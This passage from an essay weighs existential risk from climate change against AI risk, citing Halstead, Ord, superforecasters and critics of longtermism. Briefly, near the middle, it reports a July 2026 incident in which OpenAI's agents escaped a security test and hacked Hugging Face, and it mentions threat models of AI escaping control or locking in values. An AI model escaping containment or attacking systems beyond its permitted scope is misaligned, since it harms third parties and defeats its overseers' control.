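| Estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, direct risk | Extinction, over all time | Below 1 in 100,000 |
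| Halstead, indirect risk | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 1,000 |
| Good Judgment, combined forecast | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 100 |
| Good Judgment, combined forecast | Extinction by 2300 | 3 in 100 |

A few high answers account for much of the superforecasters' combined figures. Of the 26 who answered the question about 2300, 21 gave a chance of 1% or less, and their median was 1 in 2,000. One person said 55%, which would contribute about two of the three percentage points in a simple average. For 2100, the median among those who gave 1% or less was about 1 in 180,000, which is lower than Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk.

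The study is also not an independent check on Halstead. The Forethought Foundation, where he worked, commissioned it, according to the online summary of *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*. Three of the ten experts who gave the forecasters feedback also reviewed Halstead's report, and one forecaster cited MacAskill's opinion on where existential risk comes from. Kemp distrusts all such numbers. He calls Ord's figure largely baseless and says that even the best forecasters have little accuracy more than a year ahead. This is as much a reason to doubt the lowest estimates as the highest.

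The most important numbers are judgements. Experiments have established the temperatures at which crops fail and die, and there are good records of past yields. But the crop-loss studies that King and colleagues used stop at about five degrees of local warming, so any estimate beyond that is an extrapolation. Nobody has measured the effect of hunger on the risk of a world war, or how often a ruined civilisation recovers.

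One superforecaster guessed the chance of extinction from each of six causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and then guessed in what share of those extinctions climate change would be a necessary factor. The shares ranged from 1% to 30%, which put the total chance of extinction with climate change as a necessary factor at about 1 in 2,000. Doubling those shares would give 1 in 1,000, and no existing evidence could show which estimate was right.

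MacAskill also claims that climate change is unlikely to cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but none of the superforecasters' figures covers that outcome. Most of them could not see how climate change would kill everyone, but they saw a chance of billions of deaths. They gave societal collapse as their main reason for worrying about the worst outcomes, yet Good Judgment never asked them how likely it was or whether civilisation would recover.

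## Does the claim justify ranking AI above climate change?

A low existential risk from climate change doesn't by itself make AI a better use of time or money. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war and from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each over the next century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Halstead still thinks nuclear war is the more pressing problem, largely because so few people work on it. To rank AI above climate change, a longtermist has to compare the size of the two risks, how much money and work each already receives, and how much progress additional money or work would make.

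### Why MacAskill fears AI

MacAskill compares long-term effects by their significance, persistence and contingency. The supplementary materials to What We Owe The Future define significance as the average value something adds to the world per unit of time, persistence as how long it lasts, and contingency as how far it depends on a particular choice and wouldn't have happened anyway. An inventor who builds a better battery a year before a rival would have has a lasting effect, but little of it is contingent on the inventor.

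Climate change scores high on persistence, since the sea will keep rising for thousands of years. Extinction scores higher still, because it is permanent and prevents everything people would have gone on to do. MacAskill fears that advanced AI could cause extinction or fix one set of values in place for good. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it "becomes rigid", a line quoted in The New Republic's hostile review, *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*.

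*AGI and Lock-In*, another report published with the book, explains how AI could do this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across the full range of mental work. Dictators die and their successors change course, but software doesn't age, and its owners can copy it exactly. The report argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AI could therefore cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, which climate change has no obvious way of doing.

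### A worked example

The good a donation does for humanity's survival is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it the money removes. Ord estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, figures that Torres repeats in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021).

Suppose a billion dollars could remove 1% of the AI risk. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's estimate of the entire climate risk. A billion dollars spent on the climate would have to eliminate that risk to match it. With Halstead's best guess for climate change, 1 in 100,000, it couldn't match it, because eliminating the climate risk would lower the chance of catastrophe only as much as removing 0.01% of the AI risk.

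80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, puts the risk of climate change directly causing human extinction at less than 1 in a million in its climate profile, and the indirect risk at something like 1 in 10,000. It recommends climate work as one of the best ways to improve the long-term future, but ranks it below its top priorities.

| Climate estimate | Effectiveness needed if AI risk is 1 in 10 | Effectiveness needed if AI risk is 1 in 1,000 |
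|---|---|---|
| Halstead, 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 80,000 Hours, 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| Ord, 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | Equal |
| Good Judgment, 1 in 100 | 10 times | One tenth |

The middle and right-hand columns show how effective climate money would have to be, compared with AI money, for the two to do equal good. The estimates cover slightly different events and periods, so the results are rough. Ord warned that his figures show only the right order of magnitude, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* repeats this caveat. If his estimates were ten times too low for climate change and ten times too high for AI, the two risks would be equal.

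Money spent on climate change may well be more effective, though probably not by a factor of 100. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change is easier to make progress on than many other global risks, because people can measure emissions and know a good deal about what reduces them. AI safety has no comparable measure, so a donor can't easily tell whether a research project has lowered the risk at all. This makes the 1% in the example much harder to justify than a forecast of how much a new solar farm will cut emissions.

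### Is AI still neglected?

Halstead's ranking is about where someone should put additional effort now, given how everyone else is spending their time and money. He also wants governments and companies to spend more on the climate, and he helped set up a climate fund at Founders Pledge. To show what neglect looks like, he asks readers to imagine a world in which only a few hundred people thought climate change important and society spent a million dollars a year on it. He wrote in 2022 that other global risks were in roughly that position.

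80,000 Hours put annual spending at more than $640 billion on climate change and $10 million to $50 million on AI risk. The AI figure comes from Ord's 2020 book. If each doubling of either field's budget removes about the same share of that field's risk, an extra dollar removes a share at least 12,800 times as large in AI as in climate change.

That ratio exaggerates AI's advantage for a donor, because the climate total includes investment that companies make partly for profit. Climate philanthropy came to only $5 billion to $10 billion a year. The AI figure is also badly out of date, and current totals are hard to find. If AI safety spending has grown a hundredfold, to between $1 billion and $5 billion, all climate spending, at its old level, would still be at least 128 times as large, but climate philanthropy would be only one to ten times as large.

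AI risk now gets plenty of attention. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. The economist Paul Krugman reported in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity* (2026) that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were backing him. The climate writer Bill McKibben devoted an issue of his newsletter, *A human environmentalism* (2026), to the subject. He still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, but he thinks the dangers of AI are a good reason to shut it down. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) describes AI as having raced to the front of the global conversation.

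Halstead's picture of only a few hundred people worrying about AI is therefore out of date. This weakens the case for ranking AI first, although attention can also make money more useful. A campaign for regulation, for example, achieves more when politicians are listening. Some climate work is neglected too. 80,000 Hours says that few researchers study how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks, which is also Kemp's complaint. That research is a much less crowded field for donors than solar power. If neglect no longer favours AI, the ranking depends mainly on AI being the larger risk.

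### Are the AI figures just guesses?

Some recent estimates are higher than Ord's. Nick Bryant's *The Perfect Apocalypse* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Ord's 10% covers a whole century, although it also includes catastrophes that leave people alive. According to McKibben, Bill Gates thinks it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone, and his best guess is a billion deaths. Under the standard MacAskill applies to climate change, a disaster of that size would not necessarily be existential, and a fair comparison has to apply the same standard to AI.

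Six researchers reject such estimates. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that any rational estimate of the risk from AGI should be minuscule, and that climate change is the real existential threat. They mainly criticize a paper in which Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and then improve very rapidly. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or a necessary idea, and that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI.

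These are good reasons to doubt the date, but they don't show that the risk is tiny, especially over the century that Ord considers. Engineers often build things without starting from a precise roadmap, and AI already does much of the research that produces better AI.

The six also discuss an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They blame OpenAI for removing safeguards and supervising the agents badly, and say the agents had no human-like intentions. They may be right on both points, but software can do damage without such intentions, and a company that makes these mistakes with one model could make them with a more capable one.

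A broader version of the objection is that longtermists compare modelled harm from climate change with guesses about AI. The supply of fossil fuel does limit climate risk, and AI risk has no similar limit. But the figures for indirect climate risk are guesses too.

Doubt about the AI figures also lowers the estimated risk less than one might expect. Someone who gives 90% weight to a sceptic's estimate of 1 in 10,000 and 10% to Ord's 1 in 10 ends up at about 1 in 100. To get down to 1 in 1,000, they would have to give the sceptic's estimate more than 99% weight. The same reasoning raises the estimated climate risk. Someone who gives 90% weight to Halstead's 1 in 100,000 and 10% to the superforecasters' 1 in 100 ends up at about 1 in 1,000. On these figures, AI is still the larger risk, but by a factor of ten instead of thousands.

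### What the ranking leaves out

Schliesser objects that this way of setting priorities leaves out justice. There are so many possible future people that their interests outweigh those of people alive now. MacAskill says that nobody should sacrifice the present to an uncertain future, but Schliesser points out that not harming people is different from repairing harm already done. If the aim is to do the most good with each dollar, paying reparations to countries that rich emitters have damaged will usually look like a poor use of money.

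The philosopher Alice Crary goes further in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She argues that longtermists treat mass death as less urgent when it falls short of extinction, and that the people dying from climate change belong disproportionately to groups that have long been wronged. She also argues that calculating total wellbeing can't even reveal such wrongs, because recognising them requires knowing how they came about.

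Halstead accepts that people have a clear moral responsibility not to impose this harm. But a ranking of where money does most good doesn't determine what a rich country owes to Bangladesh. Someone who has injured a neighbour owes them compensation even if a charity would make better use of the money. Schliesser and Crary have a strong case against anyone who treats the ranking as a complete guide to what people should do. Their case doesn't change the estimates of where money does most good, though, and an AI catastrophe would also kill people in poor countries who had almost no part in causing it.

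Halstead adds that his ranking holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change is extremely unlikely to kill more than a billion people even in the worst 1% of scenarios. But this version of the argument depends much more on the AI estimate. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths fall to about 8 million. Air pollution, much of it from burning fuel, kills millions of people every year, so someone who accepted the lower AI estimate and cared only about people alive today could reasonably prioritize reducing fossil fuel use over AI risk.

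### Does it make people complacent?

Torres thinks longtermism gives people a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise any disaster that humanity would survive. As evidence, the essay cites a paper in which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves say that people evaluating actions can often ignore the effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. Torres also quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who said in 2014 that people spend "way too much time thinking about climate change" and too little thinking about AI. In the later *Bulletin* article, Torres wrote that longtermist writing leaves readers with a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis.

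A reader answered in the comments that the works Torres cited warn of hunger, refugee crises and possible war. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit says Torres misrepresents the view and mixes up disagreements about values, facts and terms. MacAskill's book also recommends giving to climate charities, as even The New Republic's reviewer notes. So the charge is unfair as a description of what these authors recommend. But neither side offers measurements of whether their ranking makes other people care less about the climate. Thiel's remark shows that the conclusion appeals to some people who want less concern about the climate, but he made it eight years before MacAskill's book came out.

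The fifteen-degree passage has made the charge easier to believe. The science writer Adam Becker makes it in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that Ord and MacAskill are out of step with mainstream scientific opinion on what extreme warming would do to civilisation. He relies on Torres's *Bulletin* article and a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book, neither of which surveys climate scientists. The passage deserves criticism for what it says about crops, but the ranking doesn't depend on it. Ord's figures put AI well above climate change even if fifteen degrees of warming would end farming everywhere.

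Becker also objects that once longtermists call a threat existential, no lesser threat in the present can outweigh it. This is a fair worry about any argument that multiplies a small probability by trillions of future lives. It is a weaker objection to an argument based on a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, which would be alarming even if nobody cared about the distant future.

### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

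Crary asks why climate change should matter less just because it would cause harm indirectly. It shouldn't, and Halstead and 80,000 Hours include indirect risk in their figures. They rank climate change below AI because they think the total risk is still small.

80,000 Hours also thinks it is usually better to work on the final step towards catastrophe than on an underlying cause. Suppose climate change accounts for a tenth of the risk of nuclear war. Ending all warming would cut that risk by a tenth, but so would a treaty that made every crisis a tenth less likely to escalate, and the treaty might be far cheaper. 80,000 Hours accepts that tackling an underlying cause makes sense when that cause worsens many separate problems in different ways, but doubts that this applies to climate change, because there are few ways for humanity to go extinct.

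Halstead also argues that other dangers have indirect effects, and that these should generally be larger when the direct risk is larger. This is only a rule of thumb, and climate change could be an exception because it will put pressure on every country for centuries.

AI may also make climate change worse. Hattiangadi and colleagues expect AI to account for 3% of the world's energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. Slowing AI's expansion could therefore reduce both risks, and people could campaign for that without deciding which risk is worse.

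### What MacAskill has said since

MacAskill now works on AI almost full time, as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Asked to explain the change in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI could compress a century's worth of upheaval into a decade. He also complained that nobody has a vision of how people should live alongside trillions of AI systems more capable than they are, and said he had "no clue what that good society looks like".

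In February 2026 MacAskill told Rob Wiblin, as Wiblin (2026) summarises it, that people shouldn't aim for a particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make any mistakes in them permanent. He also thought a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any one actor building it alone. In October he discussed how donors could do the most good while AI is advancing very fast, in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). The articles listed on his Forethought page for late February to late April 2026 cover subjects such as the character of AI systems and preparing for AGI, and none has climate change in its title.

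MacAskill's choice of work shows where he thinks he can do the most good, but it adds no new evidence about the climate. It also fits a wider shift among longtermists, who now pay more attention to dangers from AI other than extinction, according to Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). She suggests this may be because AI has advanced so quickly, because making it safe looks more feasible than it did, and because people worry about how the United States is governed. She also thinks there may be social reasons, and isn't sure how much the shift should change anyone's mind.

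The shift makes the comparison with climate change harder to quantify. Hubinger's estimate covers only the death of everyone, and Ord's 1 in 10 is for AI that escapes human control. Neither fully covers a future in which AI does what its owners want and keeps them in power permanently. Someone who worries most about that future has a reason to put AI first that doesn't depend on either figure, but they would need a separate estimate of how likely it is and how much anyone could do to prevent it.
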